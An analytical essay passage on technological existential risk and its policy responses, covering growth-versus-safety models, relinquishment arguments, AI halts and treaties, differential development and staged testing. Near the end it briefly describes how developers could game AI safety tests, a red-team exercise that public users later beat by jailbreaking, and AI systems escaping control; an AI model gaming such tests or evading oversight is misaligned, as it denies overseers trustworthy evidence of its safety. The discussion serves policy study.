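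Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on a third number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, a fourfold rise in consumption makes an extra dollar worth an eighth as much. When γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls by a constant percentage each year, X is finite, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate still falls, but too slowly to keep X finite, and when γ is below 1, it settles at a constant level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies that put γ above 1, though these measure how people treat their money, not how they would treat the survival of civilisation.

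Trammell and Aschenbrenner also simulate the curve, starting in 1949 with technology growing at 2 per cent a year and γ at 1.5. The yearly risk reaches 0.1 per cent in 2024, peaks at just under 0.2 per cent around 2049, and then declines, in the long run by about 0.4 per cent of its value each year. Consumption keeps growing, but eventually at only 0.8 per cent a year, because so much of the gain goes to safety. The chance of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the values partly to make the curve easy to see, so neither the 65 per cent nor the date of the peak is a forecast.

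Faster growth helps here because it shortens the time the world spends at each dangerous level, and because the prospect of a richer future gives the planner more reason to protect it now. Slow growth can make catastrophe as certain as no growth does. With the simulation's values, this happens even if technology grows forever in proportion to the fourth power of time, because safety spending then rises too slowly.

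Aschenbrenner drew a bolder conclusion from an earlier, 2020 version of the paper, which he wrote alone. In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, he declared, "It is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." But he also acknowledged in the 2020 paper's abstract that a catastrophe may be impossible to avert if a larger economy is much more dangerous and research yields less and less.

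### When the danger lies in the steps

The argument so far concerns state risk, the danger that comes with each year spent at a given level of technology. If every year there is dangerous, it makes sense to move through that level quickly. But Bostrom's urn suggests that the danger lies in drawing the balls, which represent new discoveries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore include the speed of progress, raised to a power ζ, in the hazard rate.

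If ζ is 1, each step carries the same risk at any speed. The hundred inventions from the discussion of business as usual carry a total risk of about 39 per cent, whether they arrive over a century or over 50 years. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk and halves the time, so the cumulative risk doubles and the chance of catastrophe rises from 39 to about 63 per cent. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total risk. But permanent stagnation is the safest course when steps are the only source of danger, because the later steps never happen.

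Once a good planner has begun spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values above. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that they assume a convenient kind of safety spending, which protects against several experiments at once, as monitoring waste water for new diseases does. Protective equipment doesn't fit this assumption, since every laboratory needs its own.

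Most people who disagree about stagnation probably disagree about which kind of risk is larger. If today's technology is nearly harmless and tomorrow's is not, stopping now looks safe. The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage from that version, quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), explains that this rate may be finite when fast growth adds step risk, but remains positive if there is any state risk.

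A positive rate of progress can still be very slow. Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous stage of technological development before it reaches safety. Doing so in a century carries a step risk of roughly 10 per cent, and doing so in half the time doubles the cumulative step risk. The table gives the total chance of catastrophe for two levels of state risk.

| Time taken to cross | State risk of 0.1% a year | State risk of 0.001% a year |
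|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 22% | 18% |
| 100 years | 18% | 10% |
| 200 years | 22% | 5% |
| 1,000 years | 64% | 2% |

The world is safest if it crosses in a century under the higher state risk, or in 1,000 years under the lower one, although stopping for ever would be fatal even then. So even if zero growth is never the safest rate, it doesn't follow that present growth is too slow. 2PM overlooks this when it tells executives that risk "is outrun".

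### If policy is not good

The planner in the model acts for everyone, makes no mistakes, and keeps improving policy for centuries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say plainly that the effect of faster growth could shrink or even reverse without such a planner, and they give an example. Suppose that protection improves on its own timetable, in proportion to the square of time, while the danger from technology grows with the square root of time. The yearly risk falls quickly and humanity may survive. Now speed technology up, so that the danger grows with the 1.5th power of time, but leave protection as it was. The yearly risk falls too slowly, X becomes infinite, and catastrophe is certain. (Their favourable results apply only when all technologies speed up together. Changing the order in which they arrive is a different policy.)

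Real governments fall well short of the planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, though they think it misses most of the relevant spending, such as the cost of regulations. MacAskill guessed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that society devotes perhaps 0.1 per cent of its resources to protecting future generations. Yet neither figure contradicts the simulation, in which the best policy is to spend nothing on safety until about 2049. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this feature potentially unappealing and say that small changes to the hazard function would remove it.

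Some policy failures make the world more dangerous without removing the benefit of growth. If governments counted only a fifth of the true loss from a catastrophe, as a country with a fifth of world output might, they would still spend more on safety as they grew richer, so the risk would still rise and then fall. But with the simulation's values, they would accept a long-run yearly risk about 3.6 times as high as if they counted the full loss.

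Economic growth may not fix rivalry between states. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, one participant objected that states build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that they will fear it however much they consume. Wealth pays for weapons as well as safety, and the Soviet Union and the United States both built up their arsenals as they became much richer between 1950 and 1986. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI and growth, also notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the Kuznets curve from appearing. It adds that society might not recognise the risk until advanced AI had locked in values that ignore it.

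The philosopher David Thorstad has attacked the link between wealth and safety more directly. According to an online *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objected that the early model traced existential risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made the hazard rate depend on technology and believe that the new model withstands his criticism. But Thorstad also doubted that any amount of work on safety would be enough, and they have not settled that question. Their condition that β exceeds α means that enough sacrifice can always lower the risk. This is plausible for pandemics, where money buys vaccines and sensors. For a weapon against which no defence exists, lowering the risk would require people to give up the technology and stop anyone else from using it.

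Someone can accept the model without favouring faster growth as a policy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws almost the opposite lesson from the same family of models. If people increasingly prefer safety to further growth as they get richer, then rich societies should already give safety more weight than acceleration, other things being equal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly agree, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

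### MacAskill's stalled civilisation

MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* that stagnation might happen whether or not anyone chooses it, and that it could leave civilisation stuck at a point where it can destroy itself but can't protect itself. If technology had stalled in the 1920s, for instance, people would have had coal and oil but no solar panels or nuclear power, and would have kept heating the planet.

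Engineered pandemics are a more pressing case. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill said that synthetic biology could produce pathogens able to kill everyone, and described two defences. One is far-UVC, a narrow band of ultraviolet light that might sterilise the air and surfaces in a room. The other is constantly screening waste water around the world for unknown viruses. In 2022, far-UVC was at a very early stage, and hardly anyone was screening for new pathogens. If progress stopped after lethal pathogens had become easy to engineer but before far-UVC worked, the danger would remain and far-UVC would not be available to reduce it.

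He expects a stall because discoveries become harder to make and because people have fewer children as countries grow richer. So far, research has kept going partly because the number of researchers has kept rising. If the world's population levels off or shrinks, the number of researchers must eventually do so too, and the same number of people working on ever harder problems will produce less.

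On MacAskill's own account, these trends make stagnation a serious possibility but not a certainty. Both trends matter only while people do the research, so a stall becomes less likely the sooner machines can do it. He told 80,000 Hours that if AI took over research and development, thousands of years' worth of technological progress might happen within our lifetimes. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical reply on the academic blog Crooked Timber, takes him to be saying that the trends make stagnation inevitable. That reading is too strong, and the reply itself quotes him as putting the chance of artificial general intelligence within fifty years at "no lower than 10%".

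A stall might also be temporary. Birth rates could recover within a century, or governments could pay many more people to do research. At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, a century of stagnation adds about a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. That is a terrible risk, but catastrophe would be far from certain.

The danger of stagnation depends mostly on when progress stops. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review, reports that MacAskill regards climate change and nuclear war as grave setbacks that would not necessarily doom civilisation. If he is right, the technologies we already have may carry little existential risk, and a world that stopped today could be fairly safe for a long time. His argument against stagnation is stronger if progress stops a few decades later, when small groups can make deadly pathogens and nobody can reliably stop an outbreak.

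## Global relinquishment: what would be given up and whether it could last

Supporters of relinquishment hope to avoid the trap MacAskill describes. A world that early on gave up engineering deadlier pathogens could keep developing far-UVC lamps and vaccines. Joy's argument for such a policy, published in 2000, is still the best known.

### Joy's argument

Joy begins with self-replication. Unlike a bomb, an engineered virus goes on multiplying after its release, and so would a molecular machine that could build copies of itself. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that programs could copy themselves out of control. The worst result on a network is that machines stop working, but the harm in the physical world could be far worse. Joy quotes a warning by Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, that tough artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust within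 days.

This premise is stronger for viruses, which already replicate, than for the molecular replicators Drexler described, which do not exist. Hughes cites calculations that rogue molecular replicators would probably starve, burn themselves up, or spread slowly enough for people to respond.

Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to let small groups with the right knowledge cause mass destruction. Atomic bombs required rare materials and closely guarded information, and germ and chemical weapons usually took large programmes, but he thought the newer technologies would require none of these. Knowledge is also harder to control than uranium, because it is easy to copy and nobody can take it back once it has spread.

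Governments developed most of the last century's weapons of mass destruction in their own laboratories, but Joy's three technologies come mainly from companies, which sell cures and cheaper goods and earn nothing by publicising the dangers. He thought such work would be hard to stop once it had begun. The Manhattan Project was started for fear of a German bomb, yet it continued after Germany surrendered. He also warned that the decisive step might come suddenly, without anything as large and visible as the first atomic test.

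Joy also did not expect defences to keep up. He quotes the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that even a local shield against nuclear missiles, built at vast expense, would let a few per cent through. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere itself. For genetics and robotics, too, he expected shields to arrive too late or to have side effects as bad as the original danger. He had also rejected escape into space, partly because people might take their problems with them, so relinquishment was the only option he saw left.

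Joy's claim that shields would be as dangerous as the technologies they guard against is too sweeping. Lamps that kill airborne viruses and screening of waste water both seem much less dangerous than a plague. If some defences are safe and quick to build, Joy's argument supports giving up only the technologies that have no such defence. He also leaves out regulated development, so relinquishment looks best partly because he compares it with few alternatives.

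Some of his premises weaken the case for his remedy. If dangerous knowledge is easy to copy and enough by itself to cause a disaster, a ban has to begin before the discovery, and a single leak could later defeat it.

Joy's main reason for hope was that the United States had abandoned biological weapons on its own, without preconditions. They would have taken enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then have copied them easily, so Americans were safer if their own laboratories never developed them. The same reasoning could apply to any weapon that is hard to invent and easy to copy. It is less persuasive when the invention would also earn a lot of money, as Joy expected of the three technologies he discussed.

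### How wide a ban?

Joy writes of giving up "certain" technologies but never lists the work he would forbid, and he calls golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, probably a good thing. Max More, whose full reply is *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000), nevertheless took him to want an end to all genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics.

The breadth of a ban affects how easy it is to enforce. Joy claims that verifying compliance gets harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from permitted work. Nobody has measured either difficulty, but the general point is plausible. In 1945 civilian and military nuclear work were reasonably separate, and atomic tests released radioactivity that other countries could measure. In genetics or nanotechnology, one laboratory may do both kinds of work, often for a company with trade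 secrets to protect. Joy therefore wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, both online and in buildings. He also wanted new protection for intellectual property and a code of conduct for scientists, who he thought should expose violations even if they suffered badly for it.

A broad ban is often easier to check than a narrow one, but it means giving up more. If states banned every machine that prints DNA, an inspector who found one would have proof of a violation, but medicine would lose a basic tool. Banning only experiments that make influenza more contagious would take much less from medicine, but inspectors would have to tell those experiments apart from vaccine research that uses the same equipment.

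Kurzweil favoured narrow bans, which he called fine-grained relinquishment. Researchers would give up particular dangerous capabilities and keep the rest of the field. For example, nanotechnologists would agree not to build anything that can replicate itself in the natural environment. One helpful safeguard, which More mentions, is Drexler's design for machines that soon stop working unless someone feeds them an ingredient that is uncommon in nature. More did not object to such voluntary limits where safer methods exist, but he expected less cautious developers to ignore them.

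A ban can also be temporary, like the halt to nanotechnology research that ETC wanted. A temporary ban means giving up less than a permanent one, but somebody has to decide when it ends.

### Could a ban last?

Von Neumann doubted in 1955 that people would accept such a ban. He thought that prohibiting invention went against the whole spirit of the industrial age, and that only people already disillusioned with technology by some disaster would tolerate it. More argued that six billion people, many of them desperate for the medical and material benefits, would never agree to give them up. He added that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect.

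More also thought that a partial ban would be worse than none, because responsible developers would comply and malevolent ones would not. This is a serious objection to one country giving up a technology alone. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and concentrate on defences. But every government tends to consider itself responsible, so rivals who all followed this advice would end up in a race. The advice also works only if defences improve faster than weapons.

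Bostrom conjectures in *Superintelligence* that, roughly, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. He calls this the technological completion conjecture. If it is true, giving up one technology while the rest advance can only delay it. As computers get faster and laboratory equipment gets cheaper, the banned technology becomes easier to develop every decade. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and practically none of lasting a thousand years.

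Delay can still be very valuable. If the ban on a dangerous method of altering viruses held for 50 years, people would have that much longer to build the defences. The conjecture also does not specify the order in which capabilities arrive. It remains unproven, because modern science is only a few centuries old and no world authority has ever tried to permanently keep a technology out of use.

Some restraints have held for decades. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys several treaties, two of which limited weapons that nobody had yet built. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of warships and the calibre of their guns. It lasted until 1936, although several parties had broken its terms or its spirit by then. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted the existing and future defences of the United States and the Soviet Union against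 each other's missiles. It held for 30 years, until the United States withdrew.

More was also too gloomy about nuclear weapons. About 190 states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only North Korea has used its withdrawal clause. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. A global ban would allow no country to have nuclear weapons, and nine now do, but far more could have built them.

These examples show that von Neumann exaggerated, at least about weapons. The naval treaty followed a terrible war, but the United States gave up germ weapons without first suffering a germ attack. But missile defences and germ weapons had few customers outside government, and the naval treaty did not restrict merchant shipping, so these examples provide little evidence about technologies that millions of people would pay for.

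For technologies with civilian uses, the evidence is mixed. More complained that President Clinton and other leaders moved to ban human cloning soon after Scottish scientists announced the first cloned mammal. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human since, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. But human cloning is easy to give up because few people want to clone themselves. Genetically modified crops were worth much more, and they spread despite European resistance. By 1999, according to Joy, more than half of the world's soybeans contained genes from other organisms. Hughes adds that in 2006 the World Trade Organization was about to rule that the European Union had no grounds for restricting imports, since it couldn't prove the crops were unsafe.

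Cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere may be a better example of restraint. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes the method as attractive because it is relatively feasible, effective and affordable. No government has yet used it on a large scale, although global warming has continued. This restraint may not last, since the temptation to use the method grows as the planet gets hotter.

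### What people would go without

More argued that even a ban that lasted would be unethical, because billions of people suffer from diseases that the forbidden technologies might cure. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that we overlook because it happens to one person at a time.

One can put rough numbers on this objection. About 60 million people die each year. If a new technology could prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by ten years would result in 300 million more deaths, equal to just under 4 per cent of the people now alive. Among people now alive, the delay would save lives on balance only if it lowered the chance of the technology killing everyone by at least about 4 percentage points. The threshold is far lower for anyone who also counts future generations. It is also lower if the technology would take decades to produce any cures, since fewer people now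 alive would then die because of the delay.

Hughes argues that giving up technology could be dangerous. Research on biological defence also helps against natural diseases such as SARS and bird flu, and new technologies might protect people from earthquakes, climate change and asteroids. He suggests that over several decades, giving up technology might carry more existential risk than progress. This is doubtful for natural threats alone, since the natural risk of extinction is low, and a ban on making pathogens more contagious would not stop anyone from tracking asteroids. His objection that a ban would hold back vaccines is stronger, because people would need vaccines if somebody broke the ban.

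Like permanent stagnation, a permanent ban could be an existential catastrophe, depending on what people gave up. A civilisation would lose almost nothing by never making influenza deadlier, but if it gave up molecular manufacturing and advanced AI for ever, it might lose most of what it could have achieved, including the means to survive once the earth is no longer habitable. According to More, survival alone was not enough, and relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved our chances of surviving.

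If a ban turns out to be unnecessary, people can lift it and lose only time, whereas they cannot undo extinction. This is a reason to keep bans reversible, but they can become entrenched. Officials and companies that benefit from a ban will defend it, and after a few generations nobody may have the skills to show that it is no longer needed.

Baum calls the choice a "great downside dilemma" because success would greatly improve the human condition but failure could end civilisation. He compares it to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who was penniless and seriously ill might accept. Similarly, a civilisation in desperate trouble has more reason to gamble on a dangerous technology than one that is doing well.

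Suppose that a general AI system has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 50 per cent chance of doubling the population without lowering anyone's quality of life. The expected population is the same with or without the system. If the chance of the good outcome were 51 per cent, someone maximising expected population would take the gamble. If success would multiply the population by ten, they would accept an extinction risk of almost 90 per cent. Most people would presumably find that last bet insane, but Baum leaves open whether to reason this way.

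The choice also depends on how dangerous it is to go without the technology. Baum imagines that the AI system has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, while humanity has a 60 per cent chance of dying out from something else without it. Launching the system then raises the chance of survival from 40 to 50 per cent, provided that success removes the other dangers. But people might be able to reduce the 60 per cent risk in some safer way, so it doesn't follow that they should launch the system.

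Baum's discussion of climate engineering shows why giving up a technology can be right even when doing so causes suffering. Particles put into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight fall out within about five to ten years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic interrupted the work, temperatures would rise rapidly while the survivors were trying to recover. Baum cites an estimate of 0.1 to 1 per cent a year for the chance of nuclear war, and warming may last for centuries, so an interruption at some point is quite likely. If civilisation could endure ordinary warming but not a sudden rebound, he thinks it should do without the particles, however painful the heat.

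Cutting greenhouse gas emissions would make that choice less painful, because it reduces both the ordinary warming and the possible rebound. Similarly, Baum recommends improving people's lives so that fewer of them feel desperate enough to gamble on AI. Substitutes also help. Fusion power, for example, could provide plentiful energy without a comparable risk of catastrophe, if engineers can get it to work at a reasonable price. Computing is harder to replace. A general AI system might run on any sufficiently powerful computer, so a thorough ban could mean giving up much of the hardware and software the economy depends on.

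### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has built a model of this choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. (A journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.)

In the simpler version of the model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a percentage g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

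δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here c is a person's yearly consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by c. Jones puts v(c) at about 6 in the United States today, because Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, while average consumption is about $40,000. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing extinction. The expected loss is about 6 per cent of a year's consumption, which is less than the gain, so people should use AI. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss is about 12 per cent, which is more than the gain, so they should never start using it.

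As people grow richer, v(c) rises, because they have more to live for and an extra dollar matters less to them. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, they should stop using AI when v(c) reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich, and accept a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a risk of about 4 per cent. If γ is 3, they should stop even sooner, after a risk of about 2 per cent.

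Jones admits that his yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent are "completely made up". His second version does without them. It treats extinction as a single risk that people take when they adopt AI, and calculates the highest risk worth taking:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

U is the total well-being of present and future people, with less weight on the distant future, assuming they survive the adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of extinction for four possible benefits. In the last two columns, consumption becomes infinite at once.

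| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much better consumption can make a life. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, and people care about their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or AI. This gives More some support. The main loss from relinquishment may be the medicine people never get, which would matter much more than the lost wealth.

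Economists don't agree on γ. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses values from 0.7 to 2, which it describes as comfortably covering the reasonable estimates. Within that range, Jones's highest acceptable risk for 10 per cent growth alone runs from about 5 per cent to more than a third.

Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects health. When Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at a γ of 2 falls from 7 to 3 per cent if AI does nothing for health. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because many more future people would enjoy longer lives.

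The 91 per cent figure is a reason to doubt the assumptions behind it. The model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and Jones notes that many people disagree. It also compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If ordinary medicine could halve the death rate within a century anyway, or if a safer form of AI could do so later, relinquishment would only delay that reduction.

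Jones accepts that it may be best to delay while safety research lowers the risk. An online essay, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added pauses to his model. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code that produced the results on pauses. With the corrected code, some pause is best for certain values of the model's parameters.

### Halts that are meant to end

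Recent proposals for AI, including Barnett and Scher's Halt, mostly take this temporary form. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's April 2026 *Summary* of their work separates the decision to stop from the ability to stop, which it calls the "off switch". This consists of the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI systems and projects, and to verify that nobody is running others in secret. Building it could take years, so the institute wants governments to start before they agree on whether a halt is necessary.

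An AI disaster that fell short of catastrophe might persuade governments to use the switch, but the institute warns against counting on one. In its plan, a short pause, preferably international, would give states time to arrange a long moratorium. Narrow AI systems, such as those for medical research, could continue. To enforce the moratorium, states would monitor and restrict advanced computer chips, limit the publication of more efficient training methods, and steer key researchers towards safer work. Restricting publication is close to Joy's idea of limiting the pursuit of knowledge. Controlling chips is more like controlling uranium, and the institute thinks it is promising because the supply chain is currently fragile. Chip control will become less promising if more firms learn to make advanced chips.

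The institute considers it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology. That is true in the abstract, but whoever controls the switch for doing so could favour its own projects or refuse to turn it off. The institute thinks this danger is fairly low if many countries build the switch together, and greater if one country has already gained a decisive lead.

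The *Summary* says only that development should resume once the field is advanced enough to build powerful systems safely. In a paper presented at a workshop in July 2026, Finke asks how states could tell when that point had been reached. The paper assumes that China and the members of NATO sign an agreement capping the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Progress would continue under the cap, because better data and methods would still improve the systems. The signatories could raise the cap in steps as the danger fell.

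None of the older treaties in Finke's survey sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with states that want to leave early. Finke therefore proposes four tests for any condition that would relax the agreement: it should track the real danger, be easy to verify, leave states enough freedom that they are not tempted to cheat, and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks tracking the danger first and ease of verification third.

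These aims conflict. Anyone can verify that a fixed date has arrived, but its arrival is not evidence of safety, and companies could spend the wait preparing for a burst of development. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its judgement. The absence of accidents is weak evidence of safety, because systems that are safe under the cap may not be safe above it. Someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could also cause accidents on purpose.

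Technical tests can mislead as well. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful material, but none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Relaxing an agreement's limits because of the first result would have been premature.

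Finke proposes starting the restrictions now and settling the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption of society. If the signatories could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. Finke would drop this clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of catching up.

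If the signatories agreed on nothing, Finke's plan would apparently let the agreement lapse, so a state that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal. But under the general law of treaties, an agreement without an exit clause usually ends only if all the parties consent, so a single state could prolong a temporary ban indefinitely. Finke suggests that the signatories could let an agreed group of them decide. Even then, five years may be too short. Barnett and Scher think that a halt might have to last for decades, and few governments would sign up for that without knowing what would end it.

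## Careful development: controlling the order, speed and conditions

Careful development is one way to resume work after a temporary halt, though many of its supporters would start with it, without a halt. Its five main tools are changing the order in which inventions arrive, slowing the dangerous work, requiring developers to pass a test before each new stage, licensing and inspecting laboratories, and moving the most dangerous work into a single project that several states run together.

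### Changing the order of inventions

In 2002, Bostrom proposed changing the order in which technologies are developed, a policy he called differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reprints the passage with comments. Bostrom argued that if a technology promises large profits and requires no rare materials or big factories, somebody will probably develop it despite a ban. For some technologies, such as tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can still affect how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. He recommended trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to speed up beneficial ones, above all any that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come early and biological weapons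 as late as possible.

Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. The locks on a house won't stop a determined burglar, but they are still worth having.

Suppose that a new way of making deadly viruses will arrive 10 years before an effective defence, and that each year in between carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. The total risk over the gap is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. If governments delay the dangerous method by three years and bring the defence forward by four, the gap shrinks to three years and the risk to about 6 per cent. The delay alone would reduce the risk to about 13 per cent, and the faster defence alone to about 11 per cent.

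The delay helps only if it doesn't also delay the defence. If vaccine researchers need the same experiments, a three-year delay to the experiments also delays the vaccine by three years, and the gap is still 10 years. The example also assumes that the danger ends when the defence arrives. A defence that removed only four-fifths of the danger would leave a risk of 0.4 per cent a year, which adds up to another 18 per cent over the next 50 years.

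In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for governments, charities and companies. Their model is clean energy, whose advance has helped to limit the harm from fossil fuels. They suggest delaying or halting technologies that increase risk and speeding up three kinds of protective ones, which they call safety, defensive and substitute technologies. This requires foreseeing a technology's effects and changing when it arrives, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible. They offer the approach as one aid to policy, to be used alongside other kinds of regulation.

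*Differential Technology Development*, a later chapter by Sandberg, one of the five authors, gives examples of safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s, for example, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. The military resented the locks, and some of the codes may have been all zeros. A defensive technology, such as seat belts, protects people without changing the dangerous technology. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk. For example, a vaccine that cannot spread would be a less convenient but safer alternative to the vaccines researchers have proposed for wild animals, which would spread from one animal to another.

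People who switch to a good substitute give up very little, but substitutes can take a long time to become affordable. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total volume shipped, so ten doublings reduce it to roughly a ninth. This fall took decades of persistent support. Crash programmes can be faster, and Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings probably each saved at least a decade. But both used a noticeable part of a superpower's budget, and governments paid because they feared a rival. Few protective technologies have that kind of backing.

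When many laboratories could publish a dangerous method, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Sandberg points out that the same effect helps when the project is a good one, such as a protective technology, because a single funder can start it even if all the others have wrongly turned it down. If ten funders each have an independent 20 per cent chance of seeing a project's value, the chance that at least one funds it is about 89 per cent.

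Sandberg expects the policy to work best when the protective technology acts directly on the danger, people agree on how to tell whether it works, and researchers can build on an existing technique. Encryption fits these conditions well. Powerful quantum computers could break nearly all the encryption in use today, so cryptographers are already developing replacements. But they have less time than it seems, because a spy can record messages now and decode them once the computers exist.

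### Slowing the dangerous work

Governments can slow a technology without deciding whether it should ever exist. They can withhold grants, keep patents secret or restrict equipment sales. Journals can also refuse to publish research on it.

Sandberg's survey of past attempts suggests that research is easier to slow than use. Scientists want grants and good reputations, so they have more reason to comply than drug smugglers, who are already breaking the law. But researchers can often find other funding. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but private donors and individual states went on paying for stem cell work. American secrecy orders on patents seem to have been more effective. They kept inventions out of public view and reduced further invention based on them, even after the government lifted the orders.

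Controlling something that every developer needs is often easier than pursuing each developer. A 2006 American law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites, which kept the American market from growing. The chip industry has a much tighter bottleneck. ASML, a Dutch company, has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States has pressed it since 2018 to restrict sales to China. Nielsen suspects that copying its technology could take well over a decade. Software is much harder to contain. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the code spread over the internet anyway.

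More's objection to partial bans applies here too. If careful developers are the only ones who slow down, the gap between danger and defence may grow, because they are the people most likely to build the defence.

### Tests before the next stage

Drug companies must test a new medicine on small groups of people before selling it. Governments could similarly require developers to show in sealed laboratories that engineered microbes are safe before trying them outdoors. They could also require a test of AI systems before each large increase in ability. Such a scheme needs an examiner independent of the developer and an authority able to stop a project that fails.

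Even a fairly good test leaves a considerable risk if developers keep developing new generations of a technology. Suppose each generation has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous versions but also rejects 10 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 100 candidates, 2 dangerous and 81 safe versions would pass, so a version that passes carries a risk of about 2.4 per cent. Over ten generations the total risk is about 22 per cent, compared with 65 per cent without the test.

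Developers can also weaken a test by taking it repeatedly. A dangerous version with a 20 per cent chance of passing each attempt has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Barnett and Scher write that an AI company could also get round a test by giving outside examiners a weaker system, putting little effort into bringing out dangerous abilities, or withholding important results.

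Even a company that wants to test its AI systems honestly may not have a good test to use. Researchers call an AI system aligned if it reliably pursues goals compatible with human interests. Barnett and Scher wrote in 2025 that current methods could not reliably distinguish aligned systems from misaligned ones. If a test passed both kinds equally often, the risk in the example would remain 10 per cent per generation, and the test might make people less cautious.

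### Licences and inspectors

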